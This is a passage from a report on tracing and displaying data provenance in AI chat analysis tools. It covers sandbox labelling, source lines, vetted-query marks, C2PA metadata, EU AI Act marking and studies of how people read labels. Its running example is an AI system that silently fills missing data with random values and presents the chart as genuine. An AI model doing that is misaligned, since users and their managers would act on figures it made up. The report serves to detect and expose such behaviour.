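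| Case | Labels under the simple rule | What settles it | Is the request needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled rows | file, random | Where-provenance | No |
| Random train-test split | file, random | Where-provenance | No |
| Random draws from the file's averages | file, random | How-provenance | Yes |
| Tax rate typed into the code | file, typed | How-provenance | Only to learn who supplied the rate |
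| Forecast | file, often random | How-provenance and a stored request | Yes |
| Real averages retyped by the model | typed | Comparison with the earlier output | No |
| Invented data saved and read back | file | A PROV chain across both runs | No |

Source labels cannot reveal errors that involve no invented values. The agent that received half a table and under-reported revenue used only figures from the file, so each would have been labelled "file". Why-provenance would have shown how many rows it used, and a tool with the original file's row count could have compared the two. The same comparison would have revealed the 226 missing heights in the KDnuggets test. Other mistakes can only be caught by a reader who understands the question. A full record of the shipment answer would have listed the dispatch date as an input, but a reader would still have had to realise that the customer's wait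 starts when the order is placed.

The label "file" does not mean that a value is accurate. If a receptionist guessed the waits in waits.csv, the guesses would still be labelled "file". *From FAIR to AWARE* therefore proposes that scientific datasets declare what kind of data they hold, such as instrument readings or model output, which ordinary spreadsheets rarely do.

### Tools that capture provenance

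Existing tools record provenance at different levels of detail. OpenLineage, an open standard for company data pipelines, records which job ran and which datasets it read and wrote. noWorkflow, a research tool, records the function calls and file accesses of a Python script without requiring changes to the script. Either kind of record could show that the manager's random program failed to open waits.csv.

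Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the W3C standard to AI agents. For each call to a language model, their software stores the prompt, the response, the model's name, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. It also stores the inputs and outputs of each tool the agent uses, and links these records in one graph.

Researchers tried a provenance graph, which records where each value came from, on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A model there helps choose the settings for each layer. Each decision influences the next, so one bad answer can affect the rest of the print. Engineers can use the graph to trace a fault back to the prompt and data behind it.

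A chat assistant has a similar problem when one bad table feeds several later charts. But its main tool runs whatever code the model writes, so a record of the tool's calls would contain the manager's program and the resulting picture without showing how the program produced any of the numbers. In Souza and colleagues' system, programmers mark the functions they want to record. Code that a model has just written would not have these marks unless the sandbox added them.

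Other tools track data inside the program. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes one that wraps pandas so that each operation on a table also stores its provenance, and programmers don't have to add tracking code themselves. But the libraries these tools wrap keep changing, and the tool's developers could not run MLInspect, an older tool of this type, on Python 3.13.2. A company that relied on a wrapper would have to maintain it for as long as it offered the feature.

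Tracking each value also takes time and memory. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) contrasts recording origins only for whole datasets, which adds little overhead, with tracking each variable in a Python program, which is the most general method but adds a lot. Zhao and Krishnan timed their numpy prototype on arrays of up to 100 million cells. With tracking, operations on single cells ran up to five times slower, and totals over many cells ran up to 44 times slower. On the largest arrays, tracking the totals added less than 50 seconds.

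A 44-fold slowdown would be a lot for a company with very large tables, but the manager would hardly notice it. Her file has 1,800 wait times, and averaging them would still take a tiny fraction of a second. In the prototype's format, each link from a bar to a source cell takes 12 bytes, so listing every wait time behind all 36 bars would take about 22 kilobytes. Storing only the four labels would take four bits per value.

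### What a chat sandbox would need

Unlike the developers of general tools, a chat company runs the sandbox and can choose the software in it. It could install versions of pandas, numpy and the plotting library that carry labels, and the model could keep writing ordinary code.

Numbers typed into the program would need separate treatment, because they do not come from a function that the sandbox can wrap. The software could find them by analysing the program's text before it runs. It should not assume that every value without a label was typed, because a value can also lose its label when it passes through a library that doesn't support labels. The software should mark values that lose their labels this way as "unknown". *From FAIR to AWARE* makes a similar recommendation for estimates that agents act on, on the grounds that it is better to acknowledge a gap than to be confidently wrong.

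The "unknown" label might appear often. Programs in ChatGPT's sandbox no longer have to be in Python, so a number could leave the tracked libraries and return without a record of its origin. For operations that software cannot inspect, Zhao and Krishnan mention the simple assumption that every input contributed to every output. This is a cautious way to look for invented data, because every input stays listed as a possible source. It is less useful for confirming that values are real, since a program that read waits.csv and ignored it would appear to have used it.

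The system should also keep the record outside the sandbox. The sandbox may expire before the manager has any doubts, and code that the model writes can change or delete files inside it, even accidentally, such as when a command clears out old files. The source labels contain no patient details, so the manager could share the record with the chart in situations where she could not share the execution log.

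A company could start with a simpler step, having the sandbox's operating system log every file that a program opens or writes, in any language, and match uploads by checksum. That would identify the random chart and the silent fallback, because waits.csv was missing in both runs and the log would show no successful read. It would also show that an earlier program in the same conversation had written a file of invented data. It would miss the chart with only clinic C invented and the salary answer from the typed-in list, because both programs opened the right file. Detecting those two cases would require labels on individual values.

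A tool can also stop a program before it runs. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes a code checker that rejects programs that replace a failed download with random numbers. In a general assistant, a rule against random data would also block legitimate forecasts that use random numbers. The paper's guardrails let an agent take some other risky steps if it explicitly requests them, and the system logs each request. If a chat tool required such requests for random data and typed-in results, its record would contain the model's stated reason alongside the software's own list of what the program did.

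## Ways to show data origin to non-programmers

A provenance record helps the clinic manager only if she can see part of it on her screen in a form she understands. *Vibe Analysis* (2026), an interview study of people who make data visualizations, recommends tools that show what the model did to the data, so that users don't have to dig through code for mistakes. It doesn't specify what this display should look like.

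Suppose the chat tool had stored an accurate label for every plotted value while the program ran. Two charts make good tests of a provenance display. One contains only simulated data, the 36 random waits. The other is the mixed chart, where waits.csv had no waiting times for clinic C and the model added twelve random values to the 24 real averages. With six kinds of display, the manager would see the following:

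| Display | All 36 waits are random | Only clinic C's waits are random |
|---|---|---|
| Source line under the chart | "0 of 36 values come from waits.csv" | "24 of 36 values come from waits.csv" |
| Mark drawn into the image | Stripes on every bar | Stripes on clinic C's bars only |
| Block | A question where the chart should be | A question about clinic C's missing waits |
| Link from a bar to its rows | An empty list for every bar | 50 visits for a bar at A or B, an empty list at C |
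| Intermediate tables | One table of 12 rows and 3 columns | The 1,800 visits, a table with A and B, then a table with A, B and C |
| Diagram of steps | A chart with no file leading to it | A path from waits.csv to the chart, with an added column on the way |

### A source line under the chart

The source line takes up one row of text, and users can read it without clicking. Software can produce it from a template by counting labels, so the model does not generate the wording.

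On the mixed chart, the label "Clinic C: 12 random values, not from your file" would serve the manager much better than "24 of 36 values come from waits.csv". The second label is true, but she would still have to work out which twelve values do not come from the file, and a reader in a hurry could take 24 out of 36 for a decent score. Software could write the first label whenever the invented values make up all the data for a clinic or month. If they were scattered over the chart, it would have to give the count instead.

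Partly invented values need their own wording. Suppose 200 of clinic C's 600 waits were blank and the program filled in 30 minutes for each. If the recorded waits average 47 minutes and the blanks are spread evenly over the year, clinic C's bars will be at about 41. Because these bars come partly from the file and partly from the model, the line should state that twelve bars mix her data with 200 filled-in waits.

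The line could also include the number of rows behind the chart, so a half-read file would appear as "Uses 900 of 1,800 rows". For the mixed chart, the figure would be 1,200.

A forecast would be labeled "0 of 12 values come from waits.csv", which is correct but looks like an error. The software could write "12 projected values, as you asked" instead only if it had stored the manager's request. Most charts are probably fine, so she would repeatedly see "36 of 36" and have little reason to keep reading the label.

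### A mark inside the image

Newspapers and statistical offices often draw forecasts as dashed lines, so many readers have already seen a different style used to mark a different kind of number. Matplotlib can fill bars with stripes, and the sandbox's version of the library could add them automatically if it received a label giving each value's origin. The model's code should not control the stripes, because code that replaced the data could then also leave them off.

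Stripes work better on the mixed chart, because clinic C's striped bars would be next to plain ones. On the fully simulated chart, readers might mistake stripes on all 36 bars for a style choice, so it needs words across the plot area, such as "Random values, not from waits.csv".

Using stripes to mark generated data clutters a chart. They are hard to see on 36 thin bars, and a scatter plot of 1,800 dots has no room for them. Changing the key adds less clutter. If the entry for clinic C became "C (random values)", readers would see the warning when they checked which colour is clinic C. The key is also harder to crop out than a note at the bottom. Neither stripes nor a changed key helps someone who uses a screen reader, so the chart would still need a line of ordinary text about the data's origin.

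### Withholding the chart

The tool could show a message in place of the chart: "The program could not open waits.csv and used 36 random values instead. Upload the file again, or show the chart anyway?" The manager could hardly miss this message, which also includes the remedy. For the mixed chart, she would learn from the message that her export lacks 600 waiting times, which she needs to know whatever the assistant does next.

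Some users want the tool to ask before it acts. One ChatGPT user interviewed for the WaitGPT prototype (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) told the assistant to request permission before generating and running code, to keep control over the direction. Two of the seven data scientists interviewed for *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) wanted the tool to consult them before actions that might have unintended results.

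Blocking charts could interrupt users too often. Suppose one chart in twenty contains simulated data, as guessed earlier, and another one in ten is a forecast the user requested. Blocking every chart with random values would interrupt 150 users in 1,000, 100 of them needlessly. The software could use the stored request to let forecasts through, but it would sometimes misjudge what the user had asked for.

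A block also works only if someone is there to respond. If an agent works for an hour while the manager sees patients, it must either stop at the block, leaving her with a half-finished report, or carry on, which reduces the block to a note. Once she clicks "show the chart anyway", the chart looks as convincing as before. Her director never saw the question, so the image still needs a mark.

### Links from a bar to its rows

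In this design, the manager clicks the bar for clinic C in March and sees the 50 visits it is based on. On the random chart, every bar opens an empty list, which is very easy to understand.

Chat tools already do something similar for text. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM link statements in an answer to the user's documents. The reader still has to decide whether the linked passage supports the statement, and the links don't show which statements are likely to be wrong. Bars are easier to judge than statements, since an empty list needs no interpretation, but the manager would still have to choose which bars to click. On the mixed chart, one random click has a one in three chance of hitting an invented bar, and three clicks on different bars have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she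 clicked one bar per clinic, she would be certain to find one.

Spreadsheet assistants have an advantage here. Anthropic advertises that its assistant for Excel gives "cell-level citations", and, as with ChatGPT's spreadsheet sidebar, an answer written as a formula shows which rows it covers:

```
=AVERAGEIFS(C2:C1801, A2:A1801, "C", B2:B1801, 3)
```

The formula averages the minutes in column C over the rows where column A gives the clinic as C and column B gives the month as 3. Excel calculates the cell from this formula, so the formula is the number's true origin, whereas a citation that the model writes beside a number is the model's own account of the origin and could be wrong. Neither would reveal waiting times that the assistant had made up and typed into column C, because the formula would average them like any others.

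### Tables between the steps

A tool could show the table that each step of the program produces, as the interface in Gu and colleagues' study did. The random program produces only one table, with 12 rows and 3 columns, and its numbers are believable. The manager would have to notice that no table of visits comes before it, and Virk and Liu's business users were poor at noticing what was missing. Labels from the provenance record would help a lot, because a manager who sees a column headed "C (random values)" doesn't have to notice that something is missing.

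Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested interfaces that break an analysis into parts. Their Stepwise version presented one subgoal at a time. The user could edit a list of the model's assumptions and actions before the tool generated and ran the code, and could then inspect the resulting tables. The Phasewise version covered the whole task at once, starting with assumptions about each column, followed by a plan and then code. A third version imitated ChatGPT and let users read the assumptions but not edit them.

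Eighteen people did two tasks with each of the three versions. All of them wrote Python and analysed data regularly. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed without help, for example because the budgets in a table of films needed cleaning before any calculation. They told participants it was their job to find the mistakes.

The participants, who were programmers and knew there were mistakes to find, felt more in control with both new versions and rated checking as easier, but their performance did not clearly improve. In 31 of 108 attempts, they declared a task finished while a mistake remained, 13 times with the imitation of ChatGPT, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Neither this difference nor the difference in time was statistically significant.

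Participants complained that some programs calculated the final result in one go and left no useful tables in between. One concluded, "I guess I would need to trust in this case." The random clinic program has the same problem, since it creates its finished table in a single instruction. Other programs overwrote a table, so the inspector showed only its last state. The line that adds random waits for clinic C also overwrites its table, so an inspector of that type would show a complete table for three clinics, with no sign that it had originally covered only two.

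Editable assumptions could let users stop the model before it invents data. If the model wrote "clinic C has no waiting times, so fill them with random values", the manager could delete that line. One participant who used the version with fixed assumptions tended to "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But the model writes the assumptions and can leave one out. Phasewise also displayed a summary of each column, which software calculated from the data. One participant used it to spot a category called "Unknown" that the AI had overlooked. A similar summary of waits.csv would show 600 blank waiting times even if the model didn't mention them.

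### A diagram of the steps

WaitGPT draws a diagram of the code while the model is still writing the code. Boxes stand for tables, operations and results, and small pictures of tables move along the lines between boxes, shrinking when a step removes rows. Users can click a box to see the data, change a setting, or ask a question about that step.

Xie and colleagues first interviewed eight people who had used ChatGPT's data analysis at least five times. ChatGPT collapsed the code by default, and seven of the eight hardly opened it while it was running. Six read the script afterwards, especially when the findings mattered. One remembered code whose logic looked "awfully smooth" until it turned out to depend on a constant the model had made up.

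They then tested the diagram with twelve postgraduates, most of whom were comfortable with data analysis. Each person judged ten pieces of generated code, five with the diagram and five with commented code alone. Six of the ten contained a mistake, such as failing to remove duplicate rows. On those six, participants succeeded in 24 of 36 attempts with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. The difference comes entirely from one task, in which the program sorted numbers stored as text. Five of six people succeeded on that task with the diagram and two of six without it, which the researchers attribute to easy access to the data table. On the other five faulty tasks, participants succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts both with and without the diagram.

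Even so, ten of the twelve reported more confidence that the results were correct. This would be worrying in a product for people like the manager, because a display that makes users feel they have checked, without making them much better at checking, could do harm when the data is invented.

None of the mistakes involved invented data, so we can only infer what WaitGPT would draw for the random clinic program. Its software recognises eleven operations and treats every table as coming from a file, a database or an earlier operation. A table of random numbers comes from none of these, so the diagram would probably start with an unexplained table or omit it. For the mixed chart, the random waits would probably appear as an ordinary "Add Column" step in a path that starts at waits.csv. Participants worried about such gaps, and one asked what would happen if the model made errors in settings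 that the diagram did not show.

A provenance record would fix much of this, because the software could add the label "12 random values enter here" to the relevant box in the diagram. The diagram would still take up a lot of screen space to show the manager one fact. It is more useful to a colleague who has to repair the program, since it shows where the invented values came in.

Later prototypes handle longer analyses. MUSE presents each stage of an agent's work as a card with five levels of detail, from a title, through a plain-language summary, to the code and its output. A second model reads the log and puts a warning badge on suspicious steps. Chen and colleagues compared MUSE with raw logs and with DiLLS, an earlier layered display, giving each version to five people. Participants succeeded in 90 per cent of tasks with either MUSE or DiLLS, and in 50 per cent with raw logs.

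Both layered displays used the same method to detect problems. People using MUSE could open a warning and choose from suggested repairs, and they fixed 2.8 warnings each on average, compared with 0.8 for people using the other display, who had to work out the repairs themselves. The groups were tiny, but a plausible lesson for the clinic is that a notice about random values should come with a button for uploading the file again. People also acted more on warnings about method, which had an obvious fix, than on warnings about what a column meant.

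MUSE's checks might not expose simulated data. In one invented scenario, a sales manager who hardly programs asks MUSE to verify a forecast's accuracy score. MUSE recalculates it, gets the same number, and reassures him. If the clinic manager asked for the same kind of check and the tool recalculated her chart from the table in memory, all 36 random values would match, so the check has to start from the uploaded file. The warnings also come from a model that reads the code and the log and is instructed not to warn when the evidence is weak, and the program with the silent fallback leaves very little evidence.

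*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) draws each column of the user's file as a thread along a timeline of the agent's findings. Twelve students gave it 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, in a study with no comparison system. A thread shows that a finding concerns a column, but not that the finding's values came from that column. For example, the random chart is also about waiting times. Bai, Huang and Li think chat makes intermediate steps hard to inspect, so their system, BobFlow, gives the person and the agent a shared diagram of the data's path.

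### What "trusted" and "verified" answers certify

Companies already include marks of approval in tools that answer questions about a business database. These marks look like the provenance displays above, but they certify something other than the data's origin.

Databricks, a platform that many companies use to store and query data, has an assistant called Genie. An organisation's data team can prepare "trusted assets", which Databricks defines as predefined functions and example queries for expected questions. When Genie uses one, it marks the answer as trusted. According to Databricks, the label means that the response rests on a vetted SQL query, and users can see the query and the values that went into it. The label covers only the query, so if someone had loaded invented waiting times into the clinic's database, a vetted query would average them and the answer would still be marked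 "Trusted". Databricks also warns that a value of the wrong type, such as text where the query expects a number, can lead to inaccurate results.

Snowflake lets customers store verified queries for its assistant, Cortex Analyst. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a verified query as one whose SQL is valid and answers the question stored with it. A person checks this before any user asks. Verified queries also influence other answers. In Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries*, the assistant takes the definition of an "active" user from one verified query and suggests it as a filter for questions that nobody has verified. This probably improves the answers to those questions, but they remain unverified.

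According to Microsoft, a verified answer in Power BI, its program for business dashboards, is a chart that a person has approved and linked to set phrases. When a user's question matches one of these phrases, Copilot returns the chart with a checkmark for human review and shows the matched phrase. The reviewer approved the chart for that phrase, which may only be similar in meaning to the user's question. The chart also presumably updates when the data does, so possibly no one has checked the current numbers.

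Copilot also has a panel called "How Copilot arrived at this". According to a consultancy's blog post, SumProduct's *How Copilot Arrived at This* (2025), the panel lists the fields, calculations and filters behind a chart, and clicking a field shows its table and how Copilot combined its values. Of the released features, this is the closest to a source line. For the clinic, it would list the average waiting time by clinic and month, in words the manager uses. But it describes each field as a whole, so it would not show that 200 of the waits were filled in before the data reached Power BI.

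None of these marks would directly expose invented data. An answer based on random numbers should not get the mark, but neither do the many ordinary answers that match no prepared question, so users can't tell from a missing mark that the data was invented.

Tools of this kind are also less likely to have the clinic's problem. They usually answer by running a query on stored data, so if clinic C has no recorded waits, the chart will probably show a gap. A query can contain typed numbers, but a model that writes free-form Python can fill a gap much more easily. The marks address whether the query uses the company's own definition of, say, revenue, which matters more for a database. If a chat tool labelled its charts "verified", it would suggest that the data had been checked, which is not what the word means elsewhere.

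### When the chart leaves the chat

The director may see only the slide into which the manager has copied the chart. Almost every display described so far is missing from that slide, because the source line, links, tables, diagram and panel are part of the tool's page. Stripes and words in the picture remain when it is downloaded, captured in a screenshot, printed or pasted into PowerPoint.

The other way to send the record along is to embed it in the file as metadata, which software can read but which does not appear in the picture. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A credential is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which tool made it, how it was edited afterwards, and which earlier files, called ingredients, went into it. It also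 contains a checksum of the image, so that software can detect later changes. The signature shows who made the statements and that they have not changed since, but their accuracy depends on the signer.

C2PA could describe the clinic's data, with some work. Its vocabulary for types of source, which comes from the news industry, has one term for output from a trained model and another for visual representations of data. Neither term distinguishes the genuine chart from the random one. The list of ingredients could distinguish them if the tool included waits.csv only when the program had read it. But the mixed chart's list would also include waits.csv, so a tool would need to add its own statement with the counts for each clinic, which the format allows.

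The credential would survive if the manager emailed the original file, but a screenshot would not include it because a screenshot is a new picture. Copying and pasting usually transfers only the visible image, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. OpenAI has attached credentials to pictures from its image generator since 2024 and warns users that screenshots and uploads can remove them. Cropping breaks the match between credential and image unless the editing program supports C2PA and signs a new credential. Even if the credential reached the director's slide, no one could read it there unless PowerPoint displayed it.

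Embedded metadata is therefore better suited to software than to the director. If a colleague later uploaded the original image file to a chat tool, the tool could read the metadata and warn them. A person looking at a slide can see a mark in the picture but not the metadata, so a careful tool would use both.

In a CSV table, the tool can put the warning in a column name, such as "C (random values)" in waits_by_month.csv. pandas uses column names as the entries in a chart's key, so next quarter's chart would show the warning without special software, unless someone renamed the column. If a column contains both real and random values, the file would need an extra column giving the source of each value.

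### "Made by AI" and "made from invented data"

The European Union's AI Act requires a mark on some AI output, but this does not solve the problem of showing data origin to non-programmers. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

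The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force a few days earlier gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so at the start of October established chat tools do not yet have to meet it.

This duty concerns who or what made the content. It is debatable whether it covers the manager's chart, since the model wrote a program and Matplotlib drew the picture. If it does, the mark would show that a machine generated the image, which is true of both the genuine chart and the random one. The mark would also be machine-readable, so she might not see it.

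Whether AI made a chart is independent of whether the chart's data is real. ChatGPT can draw an accurate chart from the real data in waits.csv, and a colleague can open waits_by_month.csv in Excel and chart its random, invented waits by hand. An "AI-generated" label would appear only on the chart that deserves trust.

An exception in Article 50(2) comes close to addressing data origin. Providers do not have to mark output as artificial where the system does not "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here the clinic. A provider could argue that a chart of real averages keeps the meaning of the clinic's data, although an average is a considerable change to 50 separate waits. It could hardly argue this for 36 random numbers. But the exception only decides whether marking is required, so a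 provider that takes the simpler route of marking everything complies without ever recording whether the chart used the file.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A chart of invented waiting times at a real clinic probably doesn't qualify, because "resemble" suggests a likeness, such as a forged photograph. Even if it did, the duty would fall on the clinic, and its manager could disclose that the data was invented only if the tool had shown her that it was.

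## Whether people notice and trust origin labels

Suppose the chat tool prints "0 of 36 values come from waits.csv" under the clinic manager's chart of random values. The line helps only if she sees it, believes it and acts on it. Researchers have tested these steps with labels on news headlines, pictures and chatbot answers. None of the experiments below used a chart of simulated data, so the evidence is indirect.

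### Labels that people overlook or disregard

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies that put warnings on false news headlines. In the first, a line of text saying that fact-checkers disputed the story lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that many participants did not notice the line or did not understand it. In the second, a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, explained to participants beforehand, lowered the proportion of false headlines they would consider sharing from 29.8 to 16.1 per cent. The relative falls were 15 and 46 per cent, though they are not strictly comparable because the first study measured perceived accuracy and the second measured willingness to share. On a chart, a source line in small type resembles the first warning, and words printed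 across the plot area resemble the second.

People seem to notice labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with pictures of faces, some labelled as AI-generated and some as human-made. The brain's early electrical response was larger when a label was present, with no clear difference between the two kinds. If that holds for charts, "36 of 36" and "0 of 36" in the same type and position might draw the same early response, so the label for the bad case should also look different.

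Noticing a label does not always change what people think. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, in which the label made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

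These results are less discouraging for the clinic than they look. Learning that a machine wrote an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't make the argument better or worse. But the only reason to believe a chart of waiting times is that it comes from the recorded data, and the label "random values, not from waits.csv" removes that reason. In that respect, an origin label is closer to the "FALSE" stamp than to an AI label.

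Displays that need a click are less likely to be used. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 308 people were asked hard factual questions and given answers from a fictional AI model. Four of the answers came with links to sources, and 189 people never clicked one. Participants clicked in about a quarter of the cases where they could, compared with 64 per cent in an earlier study where people thought aloud. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who ignored the links, though those who clicked may simply have been more careful. If a chart linked each bar to its rows, most of the users who need the link would probably not click it.

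### What people infer when a label is missing

A warning on one item can also change how people judge the items without one. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw warnings on six of the false headlines. The group that saw warnings rated the other six false headlines slightly more credible than the group without warnings did (0.229 versus 0.220), and did the same for the true headlines (0.542 versus 0.530). The researchers call this the implied truth effect, because some people take the lack of a warning to mean that someone has checked the headline.

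The second study, with 1,568 people and the red stamp, found a larger effect. Each participant saw 32 headlines, 16 of them false, and in the warning group 12 of the false ones had a stamp. Participants in this group would consider sharing 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8 per cent when no headlines had stamps. The researchers had told this group that unchecked headlines would also have no stamp, but 38.3 per cent still said afterwards that they thought unstamped headlines had passed a check.

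Some of this extra trust is rational. Suppose, using the same guess as before, that 50 charts in 1,000 contain simulated data, and that the tool marks 15 of them. Then 35 of the 985 unmarked charts contain simulated data, or 3.6 per cent instead of 5. A user who knew these rates would be right to trust an unmarked chart slightly more, but the missing mark would not prove that the tool had checked the chart.

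Whether the marks do more good than harm depends on what share of simulated charts carry them. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings increase belief in false news overall if they cover less than about a third of it. Based on their raw averages for false headlines, the break-even point was 21 per cent in the first study and 32 per cent in the second. People may not react to charts as they did to headlines, but if they did, a tool that marked 15 of 50 simulated charts would have roughly no net effect.

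This is a worry for the simple design that only logs which files a program opens, because that design misses the mixed chart. After a few weeks of seeing real warnings, the manager might trust clinic C's invented bars more than if the tool had never warned her.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy in the second study. A third group saw "FALSE" on 12 false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones, so a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. The share who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell to 16.0 per cent. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9 per cent, below the level with no stamps, but willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, from about 41 per cent to 35.2.

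For a chat tool, this means putting an origin line under every chart, even when the origin is "unknown". Some accurate charts would lose trust as a result, but that seems acceptable because the manager would not know where the numbers came from.

Labels on AI-made images can cause a similar misreading, in which people take a label about how a picture was made as a judgment on the claim that accompanies it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts. Half had AI-generated pictures, and half of each kind made a true claim. People who saw "AI-Generated" labels rejected more of the claims with labelled pictures, both true and false, and believed more of the false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

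The evidence on spillover from labelled to unlabelled content is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI labels on text headlines found no spillover to unlabelled ones, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, summarises research with results on both sides. Designers of chat tools should still expect users to misread unlabelled results, which is another reason to give requested forecasts their own wording.

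Participants were also suspicious of the labels themselves. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3 per cent reported seeing AI images that lacked one, though the researchers acknowledge that the question was leading. The labels still influenced these people's answers despite their suspicion.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

If users overlook a short line, a company might add a paragraph on how the assistant handled the file, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the extra explanation may not help. People in the study judged beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's advice and its stated confidence were right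 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time.

The explanations, which for the reviews highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, they raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes in the book reviews without help and had learned to rely on it less. The clinic manager's situation is closer to the beer reviews and law questions, since nothing in her chart looks like a mistake.

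Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model's answers, and a different one for sources:

| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers, and adding an explanation removed most of that protection. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might still prefer to show both. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, but if it were wrong one time in twenty, the same rates would give 77 per cent correct answers with both and 71 per cent with sources alone. The questions were unusually hard, and participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones, so the exact figures would not carry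 over to other tasks.

Later work tempers the pessimistic reading but does not overturn it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as effort that people weigh against its benefit. When the task was hard and the explanation easy to use, people used it and accepted fewer wrong answers. A bonus for correct work had a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance, the overall rate at which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. It cautions that this does not show that people could tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It argues that explanations can still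 help when they reveal an informative discrepancy.

A source line has the properties that helped. It takes seconds to read, while the alternative is averaging the waits by hand. It also doesn't argue for the answer, and on a simulated chart it contradicts the confident summary above it. Such contradictions seem to be useful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring decisions, cites earlier research in which misleading visuals persuaded people more than errors in text, and a wrong visual with matching wrong text misled them doubly. When the visual and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. The manager's random chart and its fluent summary agree with each other, and a source line would introduce a conflict.

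### Asking for a judgement first

Tools can also make users think by having them commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

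When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, but 49 per cent of people with no AI found it. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the obstacles made no significant difference. The three obstacles also did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

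On a five-point scale, users rated the designs with obstacles as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the suggestions less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. People who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a problem for companies that judge designs by satisfaction scores.

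In the clinic, the tool could ask, "Which clinic do you expect to have the longest waits, and roughly how long?" The manager might type "C, about 45 minutes" and then see three clinics at about 30. The gap should make her look again. But the question could also make her reject a correct but unexpected result, for instance if waits at clinic C really had fallen to 30 minutes. A tool that keeps provenance records needs the question less, because it can detect the missing file whatever the manager expects. The question would be more useful for mistakes that origin labels don't reveal, such as an average of the wrong column.

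### Marks on every use of randomness

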